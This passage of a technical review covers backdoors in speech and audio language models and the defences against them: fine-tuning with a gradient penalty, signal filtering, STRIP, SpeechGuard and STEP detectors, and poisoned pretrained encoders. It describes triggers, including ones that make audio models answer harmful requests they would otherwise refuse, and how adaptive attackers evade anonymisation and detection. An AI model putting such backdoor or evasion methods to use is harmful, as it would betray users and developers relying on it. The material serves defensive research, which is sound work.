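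Fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor if the data lacks the inputs that trigger it. The clearest example is in speech enhancement, which removes noise from recordings. *Ouroboros* (Zhou, Huang and Yan, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model output silence when the input is already free of noise. Normal training data pairs each noisy recording with a noise-free version, so fine-tuning never trains the model on noise-free input. After fine-tuning on 20% of the clean data, the backdoor still worked between 84.7% and 100% of the time in two models, each tested on two datasets. A defender could add pairs that use the same noise-free recording as input and target, which would activate the backdoor during fine-tuning, but the experiments did not test this.

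Fine-tuning can work well on large transcription models. Krčo and colleagues used a particular person's natural voice as the trigger. They fine-tuned two backdoored models, a medium-sized Whisper and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B (a language model that takes audio directly), on different sets of clean speech. The target speakers were the actors Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. The table gives attack success rates.

| Clean data for fine-tuning | Whisper, Patel | Whisper, Watts | Qwen, Patel | Qwen, Watts |
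|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 66.4% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) | 2.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 45.7% |
| VoxCeleb without the target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 30.2% |
| VoxCeleb with the target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning on any of the three clean datasets removed the backdoor from Whisper. For Qwen, the backdoor disappeared completely only when the clean data included the target's voice, which activates the trigger, with correct transcripts. A defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know whose voice to include.

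In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why some backdoors are easier to remove than others. Their system connects a speech encoder, which turns sound into numbers, to a small language model. They kept a poisoned encoder and trained the other parts on clean data. Backdoors that changed the transcript or the speaker's predicted gender or age stopped working, but one that made the model label speakers "angry" still worked 63.5% of the time.

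Fortier and colleagues suspect that clean training overrides a backdoor when the attacker's answer flatly contradicts the recording. A fixed false transcript does this, but an "angry" label may not, because many recordings could plausibly sound angry. This explanation would also fit the Whisper result, since that backdoor replaced whatever the target said with "I am hacked".

### Penalising large gradients

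Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for large gradients to fine-tuning. They did so after running 50 clean recordings through a backdoored ResNet and finding that, for most of the recordings, backdoored and hybrid neurons had larger gradients than clean neurons. They needed the trigger to classify the neurons, but the repair doesn't require it because the penalty applies to the whole model.

The observation seems to conflict with the example of channel C, which had a tiny gradient on clean speech. In these models, the backdoor evidently isn't in silent neurons. Large gradients from individual recordings can point in opposite directions and cancel out when training averages them, which may be why plain fine-tuning leaves these neurons unchanged. The paper illustrates the pattern with only two triggers on one type of network and doesn't establish its cause.

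Write *θ* for the model's weights, ℓ(*θ*) for the average loss on a batch of clean recordings and ∇ℓ(*θ*) for its gradient. The penalised loss is

*L(θ)* = ℓ(*θ*) + *λ*‖∇ℓ(*θ*)‖

where ‖∇ℓ(*θ*)‖ is the length of the gradient and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The added term pushes the model towards weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. Zhou and colleagues expect this to alter mainly the neurons with large gradients.

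Training on this loss requires the gradient of the penalty, which is *λHu*, where *u* is ∇ℓ(*θ*) scaled to length 1 and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ. *H* describes how each weight's gradient changes when any weight changes. For a model with 10 million weights, it has 100 trillion entries.

The method avoids calculating *H* because it needs only *Hu*, the rate at which the gradient changes in the direction *u*. It can estimate this by moving a short distance *r* in that direction and measuring the gradient again:

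*Hu* ≈ [∇ℓ(*θ* + *ru*) − ∇ℓ(*θ*)]/*r*

Write *g₁* for the gradient at *θ* and *g₂* for the gradient at *θ* + *ru*. The gradient of the penalised loss is then approximately

*g* = *g₁* + (*λ*/*r*)(*g₂* − *g₁*) = (1 − *α*)*g₁* + *αg₂*, with *α* = *λ*/*r*

Zhou and colleagues use *r* = 0.05 and *α* = 0.7, so *λ* is 0.035.

Suppose a model has a single weight. The slope of the loss is 0.40 at the weight's current value and 0.60 at a point 0.05 uphill. Plain fine-tuning would use 0.40 for its step. The penalised method uses 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.54, so it moves away from the steep region faster. If the slope were 0.40 at both points, the two methods would take the same step.

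The full algorithm repeats these operations:

1. Take a small batch of clean recordings.
2. Read the model's current weights, *θ*.
3. Run the batch through the model and calculate *g₁*.
4. Copy the model and set the copy's weights to *θ* + *rg₁*/‖*g₁*‖.
5. Run the same batch through the copy and calculate *g₂*.
6. Combine the gradients as *g* = (1 − *α*)*g₁* + *αg₂*.
7. Move the original model's weights a small step against *g*.

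Each step calculates two gradients instead of one, so it takes about twice as much computing as an ordinary training step. The two calculations can't run at the same time, because the copy's weights depend on *g₁*. The total is still small, since twenty passes through 5% of the data take about as much computing as two ordinary passes through the full training set.

### Results of gradient-norm fine-tuning

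On ResNet, with the same clean data, attack success was much lower when fine-tuning included the penalty than with plain fine-tuning. With the penalty, it was 2.92% for the spectrogram block, 0.21% for the ultrasonic tone and 15.99% for the guitar effect. Clean accuracy was 0.3 to 2.2 points lower than with plain fine-tuning.

The following table gives averages over two to five attacks per network, all with 5% of the clean data.

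| Network | Words | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 10 | 91.72% → 9.73% | 94.54% → 90.40% |
| LSTM | 10 | 94.85% → 10.85% | 94.78% → 87.11% |
| Small convolutional network | 10 | 99.62% → 32.17% | 90.58% → 80.55% |
| KWT | 10 | 96.02% → 16.60% | 91.32% → 84.26% |
| EAT | 10 | 99.54% → 2.86% | 95.48% → 95.14% |
| ResNet | 30 | 88.02% → 15.39% | 88.47% → 89.21% |
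| LSTM | 30 | 89.31% → 3.20% | 90.35% → 84.43% |

These models are far more usable than the ones that fine-pruning produced in the same study, but the benefit depends heavily on the network. Zhou and colleagues tested the small convolutional network only on the block, the ultrasonic tone and the guitar effect. After the repair, those three attacks succeeded on average 32.17% of the time against the small network and 6.37% against ResNet. The study tested both KWT and EAT on PBSM's raised pitch and VSVC's converted voice. The repair lowered KWT's clean accuracy by seven points and EAT's by only a third of a point.

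Some attacks still worked often after the repair, which the averages don't show. The guitar effect succeeded 48.32% of the time on the small network and 28.18% on ResNet with 30 words. FlowMur, which trains a model to generate its trigger, still succeeded 33.10% of the time on the LSTM with ten words. On ResNet with 30 words, its success rate was 41.31% before the repair and 42.40% afterwards.

The rise in ResNet's clean accuracy with 30 words comes almost entirely from one of the five attacks. That attack had lowered the model's accuracy to 80.09%, and the repair restored it to 88.77%. Average accuracy across the other four fell by about 1.3 points.

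The 30-word results also probably contain a copying error. ResNet and the LSTM have identical figures for the ultrasonic trigger (0.12% attack success and 90.02% clean accuracy), although the LSTM's clean accuracy for the other four attacks was only 82% to 85%. If the LSTM's ultrasonic figures are the wrong ones, its average clean accuracy without them is about 83.0%, not 84.43%.

None of these attackers designed a backdoor to survive the penalty. An attacker who controls training could apply the same penalty while implanting the backdoor, so that its neurons no longer have unusually large gradients.

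### How much clean data the repair needs

Zhou and colleagues repeated the ten-word ResNet test with different amounts of clean data. The table gives attack success for each trigger and the range of clean accuracy across the three models.

| Share of clean training data | Attack success, spectrogram block | Attack success, ultrasonic tone | Attack success, guitar effect | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
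| Before repair | 99.27% | 100% | 97.42% | 92.4–93.7% |
| 2% | 10.00% | 5.86% | 11.66% | 85.2–85.5% |
| 5% | 2.92% | 0.21% | 15.99% | 90.0–91.1% |
| 10% | 3.54% | 1.04% | 5.26% | 92.9–93.5% |
| 20% | 3.31% | 2.47% | 3.64% | 94.7–95.2% |
| 40% | 2.88% | 0.76% | 2.66% | 95.6–95.9% |

With 2% of the data, or about 400 clips, the method removed most of each backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by seven to nine points. With 10%, clean accuracy was within a point of its original level or slightly above it. The guitar effect worked more often with 5% of the data than with 2%, which may be random variation between training runs.

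At 20% and 40%, the repaired models were more accurate than the backdoored ones. Repairing the model may still not have been worthwhile, because 40% is about 8,000 clips, and a new model trained on those alone might have done nearly as well. The experiment didn't test this.

For a spoken-command model, 2,000 clips are only a little over half an hour of audio. Transcription models may need much more. Yun and colleagues had promising results from fine-tuning on up to 100 hours of labelled speech for about 12.8 times the usual training time.

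### Other repair methods

Fine-Mixing combines the weights of the compromised model with those of a clean one. *Hidden in the Noise* tested it on three audio language models with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | MiniCPM-o | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% → 65.0% | 100% → 94.2% | 100% → 23.0% |
| Emotion | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 4.8% |
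| Noise | 82.0% → 0% | 86.0% → 92.8% | 98.0% → 0% |
| Accent | 34.3% → 9.6% | 78.2% → 79.6% | 40.7% → 12.2% |
| Clean accuracy after repair | 100% | 92–100% | 0.1–13% |

Emotional triggers stopped working almost completely, but the other three backdoors still worked in MiniCPM-o. Qwen2.5-Omni began to give irrelevant and made-up answers, so its low attack success rates are weak evidence that the defence worked. Clean accuracy in this test is the share of untriggered harmful requests that the model refuses, so a score of 100% doesn't show that the model still answers ordinary questions well. The method also needs a clean version of the model, and a developer who has one could start again from that.

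The evidence for other repairs comes mainly from image models. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal activity. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) reports that this method lowered an image model's accuracy to 69% in one test. In the same comparison, fine-pruning kept accuracy at about 78%, but the attack still succeeded 32% of the time.

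Unlike plain fine-tuning, unlearning methods train the model specifically to remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) removed backdoors from image models almost completely and kept 96% of clean accuracy on average, but the defender had to know the attack.

Some unlearning methods first try to reconstruct the trigger, which may be difficult in speech. In *GDBack*, a tool called Neural Cleanse searched for a trigger for each speaker and scored how unusual the result was. The attacker's target scored 1.71, below the alarm threshold of 2, and several untargeted speakers scored about as high or higher. *GDBack* also lists distillation, unlearning and sharpness-aware fine-tuning as possible repairs, but tests only plain fine-tuning and pruning. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning is closely related to the gradient penalty. With *α* = 1, Zhou and colleagues' update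 would use only *g₂*, the gradient at the shifted weights, as the basic sharpness-aware method does.

### Choosing the clean data and when to stop

For a small command model, the ResNet results suggest fine-tuning on about 10% of the original training data. Going from 5% to 10% raised clean accuracy by two to three points, while going from 20% to 40% raised it by less than one. The defender also has to set aside some clean recordings to measure accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about four points either way with 200 test clips and about two with 1,000, so smaller losses could go unnoticed.

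The variety of the trusted recordings may matter as much as their quantity, as the Qwen results show. A defender can include many voices, rooms, moods and speaking speeds, and can add sounds or echo to the recordings while keeping the correct labels. This teaches the model to ignore possible triggers, but only those that resemble something the defender included. The same changes could reinforce a backdoor during the original training, because some of the labels were false.

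Deciding when to stop is harder, because the defender can't measure how often the attack still succeeds. Zhou and colleagues don't give a number of steps or a stopping rule. Developers normally stop fine-tuning when accuracy on the test clips stops improving, but that may be too early for a repair, since the backdoor can still be weakening while clean accuracy stays level. A defender can instead set limits in advance on accuracy loss and computation, and continue until reaching either one. This doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. After plain fine-tuning, the ResNet with the ultrasonic backdoor had a clean accuracy of 92.68%, but the trigger still worked every time.

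## Screening and cleaning recordings at run time

A developer who can't be sure that a repair has removed a backdoor can still try to stop triggers from reaching the model. Run-time defences leave the model unchanged and act on the recordings people send to it. Some alter every recording to try to break any trigger, while others test each recording and refuse or clean the suspicious ones. Many run-time defences also work for customers who can't see inside the model.

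### Filtering and resampling every recording

The least demanding defence is ordinary signal processing. Filtering, resampling, compression and quantisation (storing each sample less precisely) can all damage a trigger, though *GDBack* notes that they may also harm the recognition of normal speech. Resampling to remove inaudible tones does almost no harm to recognition, because a model that works at 16,000 samples per second never uses those frequencies.

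Filtering within the range of speech reduces output quality more. Zhou and colleagues tested four filters against Ouroboros, the backdoor that makes a speech-enhancement model output silence when its input is already free of noise. They measured output quality with PESQ, a standard estimate of how listeners would rate the sound.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Loss of quality compared with an untampered model |
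|---|---|---|
| None | 99.39% | 0.26% |
| Low-pass | 99.88% | 15.33% |
| Gaussian | 71.24% | 10.11% |
| Median | 67.96% | 9.00% |
| Wiener | 44.42% | 4.15% |

The low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, harmed the sound most and did not weaken the backdoor. The Wiener filter, which estimates the noise and reduces it, harmed the sound least and weakened the backdoor most, but the backdoor still worked 44% of the time. Ouroboros also shows that an enhancement model can itself have a backdoor, which is a risk for anyone who uses such a model to remove triggers before the audio reaches a speech recogniser.

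Everyday distortion doesn't reliably stop a trigger from working either. Krčo and colleagues distorted recordings of the actor Judi Dench, whose voice triggered a backdoor in a medium-sized Whisper model. Attack success fell from 90.2% to 81.4% with added noise and to 83.5% with moderate echo. It fell to 53.2% when they kept only the frequencies that a telephone carries (300 to 3,400 hertz). This last figure is the average of three training runs, with a standard deviation of 49 points. The backdoor must therefore have almost disappeared in one run and survived almost intact in another, so a defender who tested telephone filtering on a single model could find it either effective or nearly useless.

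### Keeping only the speech

A voice-activity detector finds the parts of a recording that contain speech. Phones and voice assistants use these detectors to save computing, and they can also remove triggers that aren't speech. *Hidden in Plain Sound* tested one called Silero in front of the smallest Whisper model. The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and a forklift's reversing alarm. The defence first turns down the volume, which lowers Silero's speech scores for other sounds but hardly affects those for speech. It then splits the recording into pieces of 32 or 64 milliseconds, discards those that score below a threshold, joins the rest and restores the volume.

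This almost eliminated the finger snap and the hydraulic lift as triggers. It worked worst against a car horn that sounded after the speech, where attack success fell only from about 90% to about 60%. *Hidden in Plain Sound* suggests this is because Silero takes earlier pieces into account when it scores each new one. A sudden horn after a long sentence may still pass as speech. Triggers were also harder to remove when people were talking in the background.

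The defence raised the word error rate from 1% to 4% at the recommended setting and to as much as 9.5% at harsher ones, measured on 70 recordings of commands for a robot vehicle. The detector also added some delay, but Whisper and Silero together still took much less time than the recording lasted.

A voice-activity detector can't remove a sound that overlaps the words, or a trigger that is a way of speaking. *Hidden in Plain Sound* also mentions an attack on speaker recognition whose trigger is a short added silence. The attack survived two voice-activity detectors, including Silero, though they were probably run at their default settings. Researchers have tried a related defence, deleting short frames of the recording, on the pretrained model HuBERT.

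### Changing the speaker's voice

If the trigger is a person's voice, the defender can disguise the voice before transcription. Krčo and colleagues tried two anonymisation methods on backdoors that responded to the voices of Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. Without a defence, these backdoors worked 42% to 66% of the time. McAdams, which shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character, reduced this to 3% to 13%. ASR-BN, which transcribes the speech and generates it again in a different voice, reduced it almost to zero. However, a defender who trusts the recogniser inside ASR-BN could use that recogniser instead of the suspect model.

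Neither method stopped an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. When the attacker's training data included anonymised recordings of the target, the backdoors worked 74% to 99% of the time after McAdams and 53% to 91% after ASR-BN. Some of these rates are higher than the original attack achieved with no defence.

### STRIP: mixing the input with other recordings

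STRIP doesn't try to remove the trigger. It tests whether something in the recording controls the model's answer. If a defender plays another person's "go" over a clean recording of "stop", the model should become unsure. If the recording contains a strong trigger, the model may keep giving the attacker's word whatever the defender adds. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, developed the test for images:

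1. Make *N* copies of the input and mix each with a different clean example.
2. Run the mixtures through the model and record the probability it gives to each answer.
3. Calculate the average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is.
4. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

Write *yₙᵢ* for the probability of answer *i* for mixture *n*. The average entropy is

*H(x)* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *yₙᵢ* log₂ *yₙᵢ*

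Suppose a model recognises three words. For a typical mixture made from a clean recording, it gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, which is an entropy of 1.49 bits. For a mixture made from a triggered recording, it gives 98%, 1% and 1%, which is an entropy of 0.16 bits. A threshold of 0.5 bits would separate the two.

The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. They calculate the entropy of a set of clean examples and set the threshold so that, say, 1% of them fall below it. This 1% is the false rejection rate, the share of clean inputs that the test flags. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. On small images, Gao and colleagues reported an average false acceptance rate of 0.46% at a false rejection rate of 1%.

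The same group applied the test to speech in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019). They used random noise as the trigger for a small convolutional network that recognised ten spoken digits, and tested each recording with 100 mixtures.

| False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | The same, counting only triggers that worked |
|---|---|---|
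| 0.5% | 9.85% | 8.05% |
| 1% | 7.10% | 5.35% |
| 3% | 5.30% | 3.55% |
| 5% | 4.05% | 2.40% |

The last column excludes triggered recordings that passed the test but did not activate the backdoor. The model recognised most of these correctly. Gao and colleagues found that stronger triggers were generally easier to detect, so an attacker who weakens the trigger to escape detection also makes the attack less reliable.

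### How STRIP can fail

The formula averages the uncertainty of each mixture separately, so it doesn't measure whether the predictions agree. If a model predicts "go" for one mixture and "left" for the next, both with high confidence, each prediction has an entropy near zero and STRIP flags the recording as triggered. This can happen to clean speech when the added recordings are loud enough to drown it out. If they are too quiet, the model still predicts the original word with high confidence, and STRIP again raises a false alarm.

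STRIP also assumes that the trigger works on any input. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested a backdoor that worked 98.2% of the time on seven classes of image but less than 20% of the time on two others. They acknowledge that STRIP isn't effective against this kind of trigger, because mixing the input with others can destroy the part of the original that the backdoor needs in addition to the trigger.

They also built an adaptive attack, training the model to give varied answers to mixtures that contained the trigger. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered and clean images had similar entropies. But the entropy of clean images rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, from an average of about 1.1 under the ordinary attack with the same trigger. A defender who knew what range to expect would notice the difference.

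### Setting the mixing level in SpeechGuard

SpeechGuard, which Xin and Lv presented at a conference in 2024 and posted online in July 2026, controls how loud the added recordings are. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the input with the energy of what the defender adds, on a logarithmic scale in decibels. For an input *x*, an added recording *p* and a chosen ratio of *q* decibels, the defender multiplies *p* by

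*α* = √(Σ*x*² / (10^(*q*/10) Σ*p*²))

where the sums run over all the samples in each recording. Xin and Lv use 10 decibels, which makes the input ten times as energetic as the addition. If the two recordings start with equal energy, *α* is 0.32. If the added one has four times the energy, *α* falls to 0.16, so a loud clip no longer drowns out a quiet speaker.

They poisoned 1% of the training data for two small networks that recognise ten spoken commands. They mixed each test recording with 100 others and set the threshold with 1,000 clean recordings.

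| Network | Trigger | False acceptance at 1% false rejection | False acceptance at 5% false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Random noise | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | Environmental noise | 1.50% | 0.75% |
| Convolutional | 6,000-hertz pulse | 0.70% | 0.10% |
| LSTM | Random noise | 2.90% | 2.55% |
| LSTM | Environmental noise | 16.10% | 6.50% |
| LSTM | 6,000-hertz pulse | 9.95% | 5.20% |

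The LSTM, here a convolutional and recurrent network, was much harder to protect. Xin and Lv didn't run plain STRIP on the same models, so their results don't show how much the controlled mixing level helps. The pulse is at 6,000 hertz, which is well within human hearing, although they describe it as ultrasonic and inaudible. Resampling to 16,000 samples per second would not remove it.

### Cleaning the flagged recordings

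SpeechGuard tries to silence the trigger in a flagged recording and then lets the model answer. It converts the recording into a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each moment and frequency. It then multiplies the grid by a mask, which ideally has a 1 in every cell to keep and a 0 in every cell to silence, and turns the result back into sound.

During training, the mask's target for each cell is 1 if the speech there has more energy than the trigger and 0 otherwise. The mask therefore learns to keep a cell with speech energy 9 and trigger energy 2, including the trigger energy, and to remove a cell with speech energy 1 and trigger energy 6, including the speech. This works best if the trigger occupies only a few cells. Random noise spreads over the whole grid, so suppressing it also removes a lot of speech.

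At run time, the defender doesn't know the two energies separately, so a neural network with three hidden layers estimates the mask from the mixed sound. Its input covers five neighbouring time steps, because speech continues from one step to the next.

Xin and Lv also applied each mask to 1,000 clean recordings to measure the effect on false alarms. The last column gives the resulting loss of accuracy.

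| Network | Trigger | Attack success, before → after cleaning | Triggered recordings recognised correctly after cleaning | Accuracy lost on clean recordings (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Random noise | 99.34% → 2.27% | 61.09% | 36.46 |
| Convolutional | Environmental noise | 98.76% → 4.11% | 86.98% | 10.59 |
| Convolutional | 6,000-hertz pulse | 99.10% → 2.66% | 94.07% | 3.25 |
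| LSTM | Random noise | 97.95% → 1.15% | 61.21% | 31.75 |
| LSTM | Environmental noise | 99.68% → 1.49% | 86.37% | 7.76 |
| LSTM | 6,000-hertz pulse | 99.28% → 1.08% | 95.18% | 0.63 |

After cleaning, accuracy was almost the same for recordings with and without a trigger. With the convolutional network and random noise, for example, it was 61.09% with a trigger and 60.44% without. The remaining errors therefore come mainly from the mask's damage to the speech. On a second dataset, of spoken digits, triggered recordings were recognisable 73% to 93% of the time after cleaning, and up to 9.38% of attacks still succeeded.

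### Both stages together

The attack success rates after cleaning apply only to recordings that reach the cleaning stage. Suppose an attacker sends the LSTM 1,000 commands with the environmental-noise trigger, and the defender accepts a false rejection rate of 1%. The detector misses 161, and nearly all of these activate the backdoor. It sends the other 839 to be cleaned, and 1.49% of those, or about 12, still produce the attacker's word. In total, about 17% of the attacks succeed.

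At a false rejection rate of 5%, the detector misses 65 of 1,000 attack recordings. About 14 of the 935 it catches still activate the backdoor after cleaning, so about 8% of the attacks succeed. These estimates assume that the missed recordings activate the backdoor as often as the others do. Gao, Kim and colleagues found that some didn't, so the real figures may be a little lower.

Raising the false rejection rate harms ordinary users less if the system cleans flagged recordings instead of refusing them. At a rate of 5%, the detector wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 clean commands. A system that refused flagged recordings would reject all 50. Cleaning them adds about four errors, because the mask lowers accuracy on clean speech by 7.76 points. The mask for random noise would add about 16.

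Training the mask is the harder problem. To calculate the target for each cell, the defender needs the speech and the trigger separately, so they need a clean version of each poisoned recording. Xin and Lv train on 100 poisoned recordings that the detector has caught, together with "corresponding clean samples (typically from the same label)". But a defender who catches a triggered "stop" doesn't have the same utterance without the trigger. They would have to identify the word by listening and substitute another recording of it. The speaker and timing would then differ, so the mask might treat part of the speech as the trigger.

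Collecting 100 poisoned recordings could also take a long time. If one recording in 10,000 has a trigger and the detector catches 83.9% of those recordings, the defender has to screen about 1.2 million recordings. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the defender would also have to sort through about 12,000 false alarms. The resulting mask would be trained to suppress only the trigger in the 100 poisoned recordings.

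### STEP: triggers that are too stable or too fragile

Mixing exposes triggers that overpower speech but can miss others. A backdoor that responds to a room's echo may stop working when the defender mixes in speech from another room, in which case STRIP misses it. Wang and colleagues designed STEP (March 2026) to flag answers that are too stable under mixing or change too easily under mild distortion, since either can be a sign of a trigger.

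In the mixing test, STEP combines the input *x* with a random clean recording *r* as *αx* + (1 − *α*)*r*. It does this five times at each of three values of *α* and records how often the model's answer changes. In the distortion test, it alters *x* in 11 ways that should leave the words and the speaker recognisable, such as adding noise or echo, removing echo, filtering out high frequencies, resampling and changing the speed. STEP needs only the model's answers, not its confidence scores.

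Invented results for three recordings show what the tests look for:

| Recording | Answers changed by mixing, weakest to strongest | Answers changed by distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20%, 60%, 100% | 1 of 11 |
| With a fixed tone as trigger | 0%, 0%, 20% | 1 of 11 |
| With room echo as trigger | 20%, 60%, 80% | 8 of 11 |

The fixed tone is too stable under mixing, while the echo looks normal there but breaks under distortion.

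The defender doesn't need examples of triggers. For each test, STEP fits a one-class support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary from normal examples alone and scores how far a new example departs from them. It then combines the two scores, giving more weight to the test on which clean recordings vary less. If *σ_M*² and *σ_D*² are the variances of the mixing and distortion scores on clean recordings, the weight of the mixing score is

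(1/*σ_M*²) / (1/*σ_M*² + 1/*σ_D*²)

With variances of 0.01 for mixing and 0.03 for distortion, mixing counts for 75% of the total. The defender also uses clean recordings to set a threshold, and treats any recording that scores above it as triggered.

### How well STEP detects triggers

Wang and colleagues compared STEP with STRIP on a network that identifies 251 speakers from LibriSpeech. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered recording gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 50%.

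| Trigger | Area under the curve, STRIP | Area under the curve, STEP | Equal error rate, STRIP | Equal error rate, STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.77% | 0.51% |
| Environmental sound | 100.00% | 99.85% | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| High-frequency tone | 99.97% | 100.00% | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Raised pitch masking a short sound | 91.61% | 97.34% | 14.51% | 8.47% |
| Music effect | 88.42% | 94.96% | 18.97% | 8.13% |
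| Room echo | 76.23% | 95.67% | 30.19% | 7.53% |
| Emotional tone | 76.56% | 97.65% | 29.67% | 6.78% |
| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% | 13.54% | 4.54% |

STEP and STRIP work almost equally well when the trigger is an added sound, but STEP works much better when the trigger changes the whole recording or the way of speaking. The comparison somewhat favours STEP, because it ran the model on 26 altered versions of each recording, while STRIP used only ten mixtures.

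Both of STEP's tests were necessary. With the mixing test alone, the area under the curve was 58.13% for room echo and 56.61% for the emotional voice, barely better than guessing. With the distortion test alone, it was about 94% for the echo and the emotional voice but only 89.52% for the fixed tone.

SCALE-UP averaged 50.01% because these speech models normalise each recording, which cancels the volume changes the detector relies on. TeCo, another image detector, averaged 22.82%, so it usually gave clean recordings more suspicious scores than triggered ones. Reversing its scores would make it fairly good at detecting six of the triggers, but it would then fail on the high-frequency tone, and a defender without triggered examples wouldn't know whether to reverse the scores.

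STEP did about as well on another speaker-identification network, and on spoken commands when the type of network stayed the same. It did worse when both the task and the type of network changed, with equal error rates on spoken commands of 10.6% for a convolutional network and 11.7% for a recurrent one. Its equal error rate was 1.2% in a speaker-verification test, but the trigger there was equivalent to a fixed tone, one of the easiest to detect.

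Wang and colleagues also played 60 triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and captured each on three phones, for a total of 180 test recordings. STEP detected every recording that activated the backdoor. They didn't test clean recordings this way, so they didn't measure false alarms under these conditions. The room's echo and the phones' microphones could well make false alarms more common.

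Nobody has tested STEP against an adaptive attacker. Wang and colleagues argue that such an attacker would have conflicting aims, because a trigger strong enough to survive distortion also tends to dominate the mixtures. This is plausible when the trigger is an added sound but less clear when it is a natural voice. The backdoor that responded to Judi Dench's voice mostly survived noise and echo, but nobody has tested whether it would also survive mixing with other voices. STEP has also not been tried on transcription, where it would have to measure how much a transcript changes, not just whether it does, because even harmless distortion often alters a word or two.

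### Delay and computing

STEP needs 27 model calls for each recording it checks, including the call that produces the original answer. Running them as a batch shortens the wait if the hardware has enough capacity, but a customer of an online service may have to send and pay for all 27 separately.

Gao, Kim and colleagues found that STRIP took 2.56 milliseconds per spoken digit, against 1.58 for ordinary recognition. That is fast enough for any voice assistant, but they timed STRIP with ten mixtures and measured its detection rates with 100. Their network was also tiny. At 1.58 milliseconds per call, 27 calls in a row would take about 43 milliseconds, but they would take 27 seconds with a transcription model that needs one second per recording.

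### False alarms when attacks are rare

At its equal error rate of 4.54%, STEP wrongly flags 4.54% of clean recordings and misses the same share of those with triggers. The number of false alarms for each attack caught depends on how many recordings contain triggers, which nobody knows for real systems. If one in 10,000 did, STEP would wrongly flag about 454 of the 9,999 clean recordings and have a 95.46% chance of catching the one attack. That is about 476 false alarms for every attack caught.

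The same calculation for other results shows how much the threshold matters:

| Detector and test | Clean recordings flagged | Triggered recordings missed | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, spoken digits | 0.5% | 9.85% | 55 |
| SpeechGuard, LSTM, environmental noise | 1% | 16.10% | 119 |
| SpeechGuard, LSTM, environmental noise | 5% | 6.50% | 535 |
| STEP, speaker identification | 4.54% | 4.54% | 476 |
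| STEP, commands, recurrent network | 11.7% | 11.7% | 1,325 |

These rows come from different models and triggers, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. If about one recording in 10,000 were an attack, a detector that caught every attack but flagged 1% of clean recordings would raise about 100 false alarms per attack. It would have to flag only 0.01% of clean recordings to reduce that to about one. The 1,000 clean recordings that Xin and Lv used are too few to set a threshold for that rate, because a defender would expect only about one false alarm in 10,000.

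How disruptive false alarms are depends on how the system responds. At STEP's average equal error rate, a voice assistant that asked people to repeat suspicious commands would interrupt about one command in 22. That would soon annoy people, and repeating the command might not help if kitchen noise caused the alarm. A bank might accept the same rate for large transfers if it could confirm them in another way, and it could reduce computation by screening only those requests.

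A correct alarm can do more than block one attack, because it gives the developer a recording that contains the trigger. With that recording, the developer can test whether pruning or fine-tuning has worked, or fine-tune the model on triggered speech with correct labels. But someone would first have to find the recording among hundreds of false alarms.

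## Building on a pretrained model that may be poisoned

Developers usually build a speech system by downloading a pretrained encoder, a network that turns a recording into a sequence of representations, and training a smaller network on top of it for their own task. If the encoder contains a backdoor, so does the finished system.

### How developers reuse encoders

HuBERT and WavLM are two popular encoders that learn from recordings without transcripts. *HuBERT* (2021) introduced a method in which a clustering algorithm first sorts short slices of audio, called frames, into groups of similar sounds. The training procedure then hides parts of each recording, and the network learns to predict each hidden frame's group. To do this well, it has to learn how speech sounds and which sounds tend to follow each other.

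This first stage takes either 960 or 60,000 hours of speech, and the largest version of HuBERT has a billion weights, so few companies could afford to repeat the training. Adapting the encoder afterwards takes much less data, and *HuBERT* reports good transcription results after fine-tuning on as little as ten minutes of labelled speech.

A developer can freeze the encoder, so that its weights never change, and train only the new network. SUPERB, a standard set of speech tasks, compares encoders this way. A frozen encoder keeps any backdoor it came with. The developer can instead fine-tune some or all of the encoder. *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark For Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) compared fine-tuning whole encoders with leaving their first few layers frozen.

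### Why clean training data doesn't help

Yun and colleagues altered HuBERT and WavLM to map every recording containing a chosen everyday sound, such as a siren, to nearly the same representation. Other recordings keep useful representations, so a developer who builds on the altered encoder sees normal results until someone plays the sound.

A filter would search the developer's own data, correctly find no poison and leave the backdoor in the encoder.

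Training the new network on clean data doesn't help either. Write *E* for the encoder and *H* for the developer's network, so that the system's answer to a recording *x* is *H(E(x))*. As before, *G(x)* is the recording with the trigger. If *v* is the fixed representation that the attacker chose, then

*E(G(x))* ≈ *v*, so *H(E(G(x)))* ≈ *H(v)*

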